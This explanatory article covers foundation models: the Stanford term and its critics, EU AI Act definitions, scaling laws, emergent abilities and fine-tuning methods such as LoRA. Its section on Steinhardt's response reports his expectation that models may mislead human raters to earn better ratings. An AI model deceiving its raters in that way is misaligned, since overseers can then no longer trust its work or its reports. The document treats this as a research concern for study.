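# Foundation models: scale, adaptation and generalisation beyond the training data

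## What a foundation model is and where the term came from

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that developers train once on a large and varied body of data, and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but there are also foundation models for images, speech, computer code, proteins and molecules. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021 in a book-length report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They applied it to any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. Their examples were BERT, a language model from Google; GPT-3, a much larger one from OpenAI; and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and text together.

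The definition has four parts: broad data, self-supervision, scale and adaptability. None of them comes with a number attached.

### A worked example

A language model can be trained on a large collection of text, such as encyclopaedia articles, novels and forum posts. A program hides some of the words, and the model guesses what is missing. Google trained BERT this way, and Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the exercise with the sentence "I like ___ sprouts". The model's guesses depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the hidden word. Training in which the targets come from the data itself is called self-supervised learning, and this first, general run is called pretraining. When it ends,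 the model can fill gaps in text, but nobody has yet chosen a specific use for it.

Suppose a film website wants to sort its readers' reviews into favourable and unfavourable. This is a downstream task, and any step that fits the pretrained model to it is adaptation. The website could fine-tune the model by having people label a few thousand reviews and continuing training on them, which changes some or all of the weights. It could instead use prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the task into the input. For example, it could add "In short, the film was ___" after a review and check whether the model gives a higher probability to "wonderful" or "dreadful". With some models, the website could also include a few reviews and their verdicts in the input and let the model infer the task from them, which researchers call in-context learning. A use is zero-shot if the model has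 had no training on the particular task or dataset.

The training data have to be broad because the developer doesn't know in advance who will use the model, which could be a film website one week and a law firm the next. Self-supervision avoids the cost of labelling data. Developers had been pretraining image models on labelled collections such as ImageNet for at least a decade, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that the cost of labels limited the practical benefits of pretraining. A model that must predict parts of its own input may also learn more than one that only chooses from a short list of labels. Scale covers the size of the model, the quantity of data and the computing power. Adaptability makes the model a foundation, because a model that fills gaps in sentences is of little use until someone adapts it to a task.

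### From shared algorithms to shared models

Neural networks and self-supervised learning, the methods behind foundation models, had both existed for decades by 2021, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. Self-supervised learning had dominated the early days of deep learning, until labelled datasets grew large enough to displace it. Bommasani and colleagues present foundation models as the third step in a history of about thirty years, through which they trace emergence and homogenisation. By emergence they mean that training induces a behaviour nobody explicitly built, though many researchers use the word more narrowly, for an ability that appears only above a certain scale. Homogenisation is the reuse of the same few methods or models across many applications.

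Machine learning began to spread through AI in the 1990s. Until then, programmers had mostly specified how to solve a problem. With machine learning, they supplied examples, and a learning algorithm inferred the method from them. A single algorithm, such as logistic regression, could serve many applications. For language and images, though, experts still had to write code that turned the raw material into a form the algorithm could use. For film reviews, they might write a program that counts words like "dull" and "masterpiece", and the algorithm would then learn how much weight to give each count.

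From around 2010, deep learning eliminated much of that manual work. Developers fed raw pixels to neural networks with many layers, and the networks learned useful features during training. Different applications now shared an architecture, the design of the network.

In the third step, which began at the end of 2018 around the arrival of BERT, applications share the trained model itself. Self-supervised language modelling had been one subfield of language processing among several, but from 2019 the rest of the field built on it, and almost every leading system was an adaptation of BERT or one of a few similar models. Whole abilities also emerge at this step, as they did in GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and people found that they could set it a new task through the prompt alone. Nobody had specifically trained it for this in-context learning, and according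 to Bommasani and colleagues nobody had anticipated it. Because applications share a model, any flaw in it can pass to everything that people build from it.

Vision researchers were already sharing networks pretrained on ImageNet before BERT appeared in 2018, but after that, more of the work in a field came to depend on a few models.

Bommasani and colleagues write that, on the technical side, transfer learning makes foundation models possible and scale makes them powerful. Transfer learning means using what a model has learned on one task for another, such as applying what it learned from recognising objects in photographs to recognising activities in videos. Without it, a model trained to guess missing words could do only that, whereas in practice the same weights also help with judging a review. Transfer learning explains why the approach can work, but small pretrained models had existed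 for years without transforming the field.

The progression in language models began with word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same representation whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Models that learned to predict the next word then represented words in context. The models of 2018 and 2019 did this with a new architecture, the Transformer, and far more data. This scale depended on a combination of three developments. Graphics processors, the chips used for training, had improved about tenfold in throughput and memory over four years. The Transformer could exploit them because it runs much of its computation in parallel. Self-supervision let models learn from unlabelled text, which removed the shortage of training material.

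### Choosing the name

The Stanford group's report gives some of the reasons for coining a new term, and *Reflections on Foundation Models*, an October 2021 follow-up that Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang wrote for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives more. The group found "language model" too narrow, because the class includes models of images and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective. "Pretrained model" suggested to them that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining, and it didn't convey to people outside machine learning how much research and deployment were changing. "General-purpose model" captured the many uses but hid the fact that the model is unfinished and needs adaptation. The group also considered many invented terms, including "polymodel", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model", and held a tournament between the candidates.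 "Foundation model" won, though it was not everyone's favourite even within the centre.

The group used the word "foundation" to convey two things. A foundation is laid first and is of no use by itself, and everything built on it depends on it, so a badly made one is dangerous. Bommasani and Liang write that the existing models "provide shaky foundations in significant ways", so the word was not meant to imply that they were sound. They also preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because "shaky foundations" is ordinary English, whereas "foundational" would have implied that the models supply fundamental principles.

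In the original report, Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" partly for its associations with stability, safety and security, but wrote in the same passage that they could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy. That position is perhaps too careful for a name to convey, and readers who met the term without the explanation would naturally take it as a recommendation.

### The objections

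Two critical responses appeared on the Stanford centre's own website in October 2021. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik (2021) liked the idea of training a big generic model and then fine-tuning it. He pointed out that his own group at Berkeley had done this in 2014, when it pretrained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to detect objects. But he questioned whether large language models offer a template for all of AI research, a stronger claim that he read in the word "foundation", though he allowed that the authors might not have intended it.

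Malik based his objection on the embodiment hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent senses and acts in an environment, the way a baby does. A model trained only on text has done neither. He therefore called large language models "castles in the air", meaning that they were useful but had nothing holding them up. He also said that in his forty years in the field, researchers had over-invested in whatever paradigm was current. He thought it made sense for large companies to put money into language models, but that universities ought to pursue a range of approaches.

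In the Stanford HAI reply, Bommasani and Liang agree with Malik's list of what matters (perception, action, common-sense physics and so on), which they quote, but deny that foundation models have to do without these things. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, MERLOT learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. Bommasani and Liang do not defend the stronger claim that foundation models alone are the foundation of AI, which they write that they "neither claim nor believe". They also expect research on these models to help other lines of work and see no need for it to displace them.

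This answers the complaint about text well, but it is weaker on embodiment, because a model trained on a great many videos has data on other people's actions and no experience of acting itself.

Gary Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, were much more critical. They note that elsewhere in computing, developers can depend on a foundation, as when someone writing a word processor counts on the operating system to store and retrieve files with almost perfect reliability. They argue that a foundation for AI should be similarly reliable at absorbing information, reasoning with it and interpreting what people say, and that GPT-3 and BERT were not. When they gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model had the person drink it and die. In a test by the linguist Allyson Ettinger, BERT completed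 both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird".

They listed what they thought a real foundation would need, including a running model of the world, knowledge that a system can reuse in new inferences, and a grasp of how the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts. They also made five complaints about the report: that the new label was misleading; that it offered no mechanism for achieving many of its hopes; that it neglected linguistics, psychology and older machine learning; that the practical impact so far had been modest outside a few language applications; and that Stanford's backing of one approach would deprive the others of resources.

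Bommasani and Liang thank Davis and Marcus for their commentary but do not answer them by name. Even so, parts of their Stanford HAI reply are relevant to Davis and Marcus's argument, especially the distinction between "foundation" and "foundational". Bommasani and Liang also suggest combining foundation models with methods that impose structure from above, such as causal networks and formal systems. The model would make fast guesses for a slower, more deliberate procedure to use. This goes some way towards what Marcus and Davis wanted, but it remains the kind of hope for future research that they had complained about.

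The juice and robin examples are evidence only about models from 2018 to 2020. The same limit applies to the pair's view that such models had no natural way to work with databases. Their point about the word "foundation" holds up better, because adaptability and reliability are different properties and the 2021 definition covers only adaptability. A model can therefore qualify as a foundation model and still be a bad thing to build on. The Stanford group agreed, so much of the remaining dispute was about whether the name concealed this.

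### How firm is the definition?

The term "foundation model" is not very precisely defined. According to the report's section on whether such models could understand language, it has no precise technical definition and is an informal label for a large and changing family of models. The section adds that self-supervision is arguably the one defining characteristic they all share. By that standard, anything that learns patterns of co-occurrence from sequences of symbols counts, whether the symbols are words, sensor readings or database files. The report's main definition, however, puts "generally" before self-supervision, which makes it typical but not required. A footnote in the section on law gives a third definition, which is any self-supervised pretrained model that people use to adapt quickly to new contexts with little supervised learning.

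The discrepancy affects whether some models count as foundation models. Researchers who work with tabular data use the term for models trained on labelled artificial datasets. The strict version excludes these models, but the main definition allows them if the artificial data are broad enough and the models adapt to enough tasks. The main definition is more useful because it focuses on what people can do with a model after training.

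### The term in European law

The EU adopted the idea in its AI Act under almost the same name that the Stanford group had rejected. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the first draft of the Act did not include general-purpose models. ChatGPT's popularity then took legislators by surprise in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Article 3(63) of the final text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. Much like the Stanford definition, it includes models trained with self-supervision at scale but does not require that method. However,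 it emphasises whether a model is already competent at many tasks, while Bommasani and colleagues emphasise whether people can adapt it to them.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital to the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computation instead. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only an indication. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that exceeds it but does not count because it can only transcribe speech. A company that fine-tunes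 someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.

Under the Act, a model above 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has further duties. The July 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) changed other definitions in Article 3 but not this one or the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported that tens of models would soon cross the upper threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal questions, which the office sent to providers on 24 August.

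The two terms overlap heavily for large language models but much less for other models, though journalists often treat them as synonyms. For example, a model that only forecasts time series might serve thousands of businesses as a foundation model and still fall outside the Commission's criterion, because it doesn't generate language or images.

### Three sources of data, and two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

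One of Marcus and Davis's complaints was that the Stanford report never mentions overfitting, the tendency of a learning system to memorise superficial patterns and miss the underlying generalities. The report does devote a section to a related problem, how a model handles cases from a different source, or distribution, than its training data. An ordinary machine learning system involves two distributions, the training data and the test data, while a foundation model involves three.

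Bommasani and colleagues illustrate three data distributions with a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Developers pretrain the model on unlabelled images from across the world (p_pre). They then fine-tune it on images from Nigeria labelled with how poor each place is (p_ID, the task's "in-distribution" training data). They test it on images from Malawi, where labels are scarce (p_OOD, for "out-of-distribution").

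The hope is that pretraining has already taught the model to pick out useful features anywhere, so that the Nigerian labels only have to connect those features with poverty. That connection may not hold in Malawi, because a model can rely on something that accompanies the right answer in one place but not in another. An image classifier, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The Stanford researchers expected pretraining to help with many changes in data source, but they did not expect it to solve this problem reliably.

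Malawi is "out-of-distribution" only relative to the labelled data for the task, since the pretraining data covered the whole world. A few paragraphs later, the same authors warn that people will increasingly use foundation models "far beyond the training distribution", because the models need few or no labelled examples. Zero-shot use involves no labelled training set, so here "the training distribution" can only mean the pretraining data. One of their examples is CLIP, which did badly on satellite images without further training on them.

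The two meanings can give different answers, because a case can be outside the task's data but not the pretraining data, or the reverse. If the film website fine-tunes its model on film reviews and then tries it on restaurant reviews, the new cases are outside the task's data, though the pretraining data probably included plenty of restaurant reviews. Reviews in a language absent from the pretraining data would be outside both. In the opposite case, a hospital might take a model pretrained on everyday photographs, fine-tune it on its own scans and test it on more scans from the same machine. Those scans are in-distribution for the task but quite unlike anything in the pretraining data. Bommasani and colleagues report that pretraining on ImageNet did little to improve large models' performance on medical images.

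So a good result in Malawi would show that the model does not depend on peculiarities of the Nigerian labels, but not that it works on kinds of landscape absent from its training data. Establishing that requires knowing what the pretraining data contained, which outsiders can't check if the developer keeps those data private. They may not even be able to rule out contamination, where the test items or near copies of them were in the pretraining data.

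## Pretraining and what scale adds

Pretraining reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Everything the film website later gets out of the model is a by-product of this process. Developers can forecast fairly well how far the loss will fall as they spend more, often before they start the expensive run, but they have a much harder time forecasting what the finished model will be able to do.

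### One training step

BERT learned by filling gaps in text, while GPT-3 and most of the models behind chatbots learned by predicting the next word from the words before it. For example, the training text might contain the sentence "The film was a complete waste of time", and the model would have to predict "waste" from "The film was a complete". A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The Transformer combines these lists, layer by layer, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Waste" might get 0.20 and "triumph" 0.15, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

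The next token in the text is "waste", so the cross-entropy loss for this prediction is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. It would have been 0.69 if "waste" had been given a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 with a probability of 0.01. The training procedure then works backwards through the network and calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. At the output, this pushes the score for "waste" up in proportion to 0.80 (the gap between 0.20 and 1) and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its probability. Next time, "waste" might get a probability of 0.21. A real training step averages over a large batch of passages, and almost every position in every passage supplies a prediction.

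The average cross-entropy loss cannot reach zero, because people could continue most sentences in several ways. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of "The food was", which might lead to "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". The loss is lowest, but still above zero, when the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly.

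### From pretraining loss to task loss

None of this mentions sorting reviews, so it needs explaining why a low loss on next words should help with that. In their chapter on theory, Bommasani and colleagues split the problem into two minimisations. Let p_pre be the distribution of pretraining text, θ the model's weights and ℓ_pre(x; θ) the loss on a passage x. The pretraining loss is

L_pre(θ) = the average of ℓ_pre(x; θ) over all x from p_pre.

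The developer has only a sample of that text, and minimising the loss on the sample gives the trained weights, θ̂. Adaptation then chooses some further parameters, γ. In the simplest case, called linear probing, the pretrained weights stay fixed and γ is a set of weights for adding up the model's internal features into a verdict. (Fine-tuning fits the same scheme, with γ including the model's own weights.) The adaptation loss is

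L_adapt(γ, θ̂) = the average of ℓ_adapt(x; γ, θ̂) over all x from p_task,

where p_task is the distribution of the website's reviews. Among all the choices of γ that are simple enough, one has the lowest loss, and that lowest value is the minimal adaptation loss, L\*_adapt(θ̂). The website will probably miss it, because it has a few thousand labelled reviews and not every review that anyone could write. If γ_task is what it gets from its sample, then

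L_adapt(γ_task, θ̂) ≤ L\*_adapt(θ̂) + generalisation error.

The generalisation error comes from working from a sample, and theorists had long studied it for ordinary supervised learning. The minimal adaptation loss is specific to foundation models. It depends on whether the pretrained model already represents what the task requires, and more labelled reviews can't reduce it. So the open question is when a low loss on one distribution implies that a good, simple adaptation exists for another. The adaptation has to be simple because, without a limit on complexity, it could be a whole new model trained from scratch, and the pretraining would be irrelevant. The scheme also leaves out in-context learning, which trains no parameters.

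Saunshi and colleagues proved one answer, for text classification with next-word models. They begin by turning the classification task into sentence completion, as the film website could do by comparing "wonderful" with "dreadful" at the end of a review. They call a task *natural* if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with a small loss, τ, and no weight larger than some limit, W. If the model's pretraining loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, then

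task loss ≤ τ + W√(2ε/κ).

Here κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the pretraining data cover the task. Each of the task's texts must be at least κ times as common in pretraining as in the task. A better language model has a lower ε and so a better guarantee, though ε must fall to a quarter to halve the second term. Coverage matters because ε is only an average. If reviews make up a thousandth of the pretraining text, the model's excess loss on them could be a thousand times ε, which would make the second term about 32 times larger. If the task includes texts that could never occur in pretraining, κ is zero and there is no guarantee. The theorem therefore covers transfer from one task to another, but not to kinds of text outside the pretraining distribution.

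Their experiments support the assumption about sentence completion reasonably well. With a small version of GPT-2, a linear classifier that used the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words correctly labelled 82.6% of sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier that used all the model's internal features reached 87.5%, and fine-tuning the whole model reached 91.4%. The word probabilities therefore capture much, but not all, of what the model offers for this task.

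Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found cases where models with nearly the same pretraining loss differ substantially on later tasks. They generated artificial sentences from a random grammar, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss (3.196), and pretrained two networks of the same design and size, with 235 million parameters. They trained the first normally and the second with an extra objective meant to worsen its performance on later tasks without affecting its predictions. Their final losses were almost equal, at 3.204 and 3.206. On a task that required identifying a hidden part of a sentence's grammatical structure, a linear classifier scored 89.9% on top of the first network and 83.1% on top of the second.

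The researchers also tested a "look-up table", an imaginary model whose features are just the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible pretraining loss, and it scored 71.2%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a task about hidden grammar need not be natural in the required sense. But it means that pretraining loss alone doesn't determine what a model is good for, since how a network arrives at its probabilities also matters.

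Liu and colleagues attribute differences in transfer between models with the same loss to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions even after the loss has stopped falling. In their experiments, flatter models transferred better, and larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss. These results come from simplified data and from models close to the minimum loss, where the effect is strongest. They note that nobody could repeat the test on models of real text, which were too far from that minimum.

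### Predicting the loss

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of a language model falls smoothly, following a power law, as its size, data or computation increases. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would have taken about ten thousand times as many parameters. The textbook attributes the law's influence to its regularity over many orders of magnitude, which let researchers use small models to predict the loss of a large one.

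The 2020 study also recommended using additional computation mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, the recommended model was 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on the same number, or about one token per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were far too big for their data. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula

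L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the final pretraining loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

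To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34 (about 4,868), or 0.083. The data term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94, or a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. The same calculation gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher.

Training Gopher took about as much computation as training Chinchilla. The usual estimate is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations. That makes about 5 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla nevertheless did better on a wide range of tests, so a difference in loss that looks trivial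 can evidently matter a good deal in practice. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

The constants turned out to be wrong, or at least badly fitted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They noticed that the DeepMind team had reported an uncertainty so small that it would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original researchers confirmed the cause, which was that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published exponents were also rounded, which made the fit worse. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the different constants give:

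| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The new constants barely change the predicted loss, but they change how it is divided between the size and data terms, and therefore the recommended balance of model size and data. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants give products of 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit would have recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although the DeepMind team used 20 and its two other methods supported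 roughly that figure. With the new constants, both products are about 0.028, so the corrected formula also supports the team's choice.

A later check also supported the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the ratio. However, the rule only minimises training loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run once trained.

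The formula itself has done less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the small runs used to fit it and the large run being predicted. Scaling laws were attractive because they promised to predict large runs from small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen some curvature in their results and left it for later work. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the formula generally fitted worse than a neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D.

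The constants can also depend on the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) considers whether developers who have run out of new text should repeat what they have or build a larger model. An earlier analysis used DeepMind's constants and favoured repetition. Refitting the constants to that analysis's own training runs reversed the recommendation in favour of a larger model.

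No one has fully explained why the curve has this shape. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the three terms from a standard way of dividing up a learner's error, but the exponents they measured were well below the value of about one half that results for simpler cases had suggested. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

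The estimates of E allow a rough check on the theorem about natural tasks. Chinchilla's ε is its loss minus E, which is between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on whose constants one uses. Even in the most favourable case, with W and κ both equal to 1, the second term in the bound is at least 0.56. By comparison, a useless classifier that gives every review a score of zero has a loss of 1 under one of the loss measures the theorem covers. With realistic values of W and κ, the bound would probably exceed 1. The theorem may identify a real reason why better prediction helps, but it can't explain the size of the benefit.

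### Abrupt abilities

The smooth curve describes the average loss over all text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which performance instead stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply. The paper uses "emergent" in the narrower sense, for an ability that only the larger models have and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

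Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear only once models reach a certain scale, such as arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on this task over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers had suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested a model that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower such thresholds.

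In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and only a fully correct answer gets credit. The chance of credit is then p^10.

| Success at each step | Success on the whole answer |
|---|---|
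| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts success from 11% to 60%, while the earlier rise from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes it. The model may have been improving steadily. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers gave credit for individual digits in addition problems, scores improved gradually and predictably.

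Wei and colleagues had considered this possibility. For six tasks they measured the cross-entropy of the right answer, and it improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They doubted this was the whole explanation, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

Later work gives them some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, using MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy began to rise only once the loss fell below a threshold. The same happened with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and a score based on squared errors in the probabilities.

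*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes another source of jumps. The researchers trained small models repeatedly on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure. Developers can rarely afford to train a very large model many times. If they train only one model of each size, chance may determine which cluster each model falls into, and the graph could show a jump where only the odds of success had changed.

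The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but it doesn't explain every case. It also matters less to users than to forecasters. Someone who needs a correct total gets no benefit from nine right steps out of ten, so for them the ability does appear late and quickly, even though a forecaster who had measured p could have predicted it.

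### How well can anyone forecast abilities now?

Pretraining losses at smaller scales generally do not predict task performance at large scales very well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on such predictions and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of this irregularity.

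Part of the trouble is that developers change their data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that two models trained with the same amount of compute can perform differently on a task because they learned from different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which pretraining loss corresponded closely to ability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when size, architecture and tokenisation changed. Liu and colleagues did find unequal scores at equal loss, but their models were close to the minimum loss and one was deliberately trained to perform worse. For ordinary models of real text, differences in data seem to be the bigger complication.

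The average loss also doesn't show what a model has improved at. One model might improve mainly at punctuation and another at arithmetic, with the same effect on the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a method that trains a neural network to predict task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were on average 44% better than those of the usual approach, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss.

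As of late 2026, a developer who keeps the data fixed and measures the right things on many small models has a reasonable chance of forecasting how a larger one will do on a known test. An outsider comparing models from different companies has a much worse chance, and usually doesn't know what data the models were trained on. All these methods begin with a list of tasks, so they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

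### Risks that present models do not show

Jacob Steinhardt's response to the Stanford report, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, centres on emergence. He agrees that emergence and homogenisation are the two most important themes, but complains that the report did not follow them to their logical conclusions. He uses "emergence" to mean a change in kind that results from a change in quantity, such as ice melting as the temperature rises. If models change in this way as they grow, a survey of the dangers of present models will miss some of the dangers of later ones.

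Steinhardt expected new abilities to appear routinely, some of them suddenly. A sudden gain in hacking ability, for example, could enable new misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected models to start deceiving people as they became better at planning and more aware of their circumstances. Developers increasingly trained models on human ratings, and a model can sometimes get a better rating by misleading the rater than by doing the job well.

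He also argued that new abilities can spread faster than institutions respond. In the cases he had seen, an ability took between six months and five years to go from its first signs to general use, whereas institutions often take years or decades to respond to a technology. Homogenisation makes this worse, because a model or its huge training dataset is hard to change once a lot depends on it. He therefore wanted researchers to forecast future systems and look for dangerous behaviour in advance, planning about a decade ahead.

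One of his main examples was GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared with a thirtyfold increase in model size. The 2023 reply explains this kind of example best, which weakens the comparison with melting ice. It weakens the argument about speed less, because that argument requires only that abilities arrive faster than institutions can react. This can happen even when abilities improve smoothly, if they improve steeply or nobody is measuring the right quantity.

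It can be difficult to show that even an existing model lacks an ability. Bommasani and colleagues mention that GPT-3 became far better at addition when people put commas in the numbers. A test without commas would have underestimated the model's ability to add, and there are too many ways of wording a task to try them all.

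## Adaptation by fine-tuning

The film website now has a pretrained model and a few thousand labelled reviews, and must decide how many of the model's weights to change. Changing more of them usually improves the results on reviews like the labelled ones, but it takes more computation and can damage features that would have helped with other kinds of review.

### Three ways to change a model

Linear probing keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a classifier on the model's features, the numbers output by its last layer. With 4,096 features, a two-class classifier has about 4,096 weights to train.

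LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the inside of the model in a restricted way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it at Microsoft on the hypothesis that a task requires a much simpler change than the number of weights suggests. The weights of one layer form a matrix, W. The developer freezes W, trains two thin matrices called B and A, and uses the sum

W + BA

in place of W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a layer's width and 8 as the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, whereas B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The product BA can alter every entry of W, but only through combinations of eight patterns. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training,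 the developer can add BA to W permanently, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. For GPT-3 this took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, according to Hu and colleagues, because the usual training procedure also stores two running averages for each weight it adjusts. LoRA reduced that to 350 gigabytes, and it saves much more in storage. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred LoRA updates of 35 megabytes each takes about 354 gigabytes.

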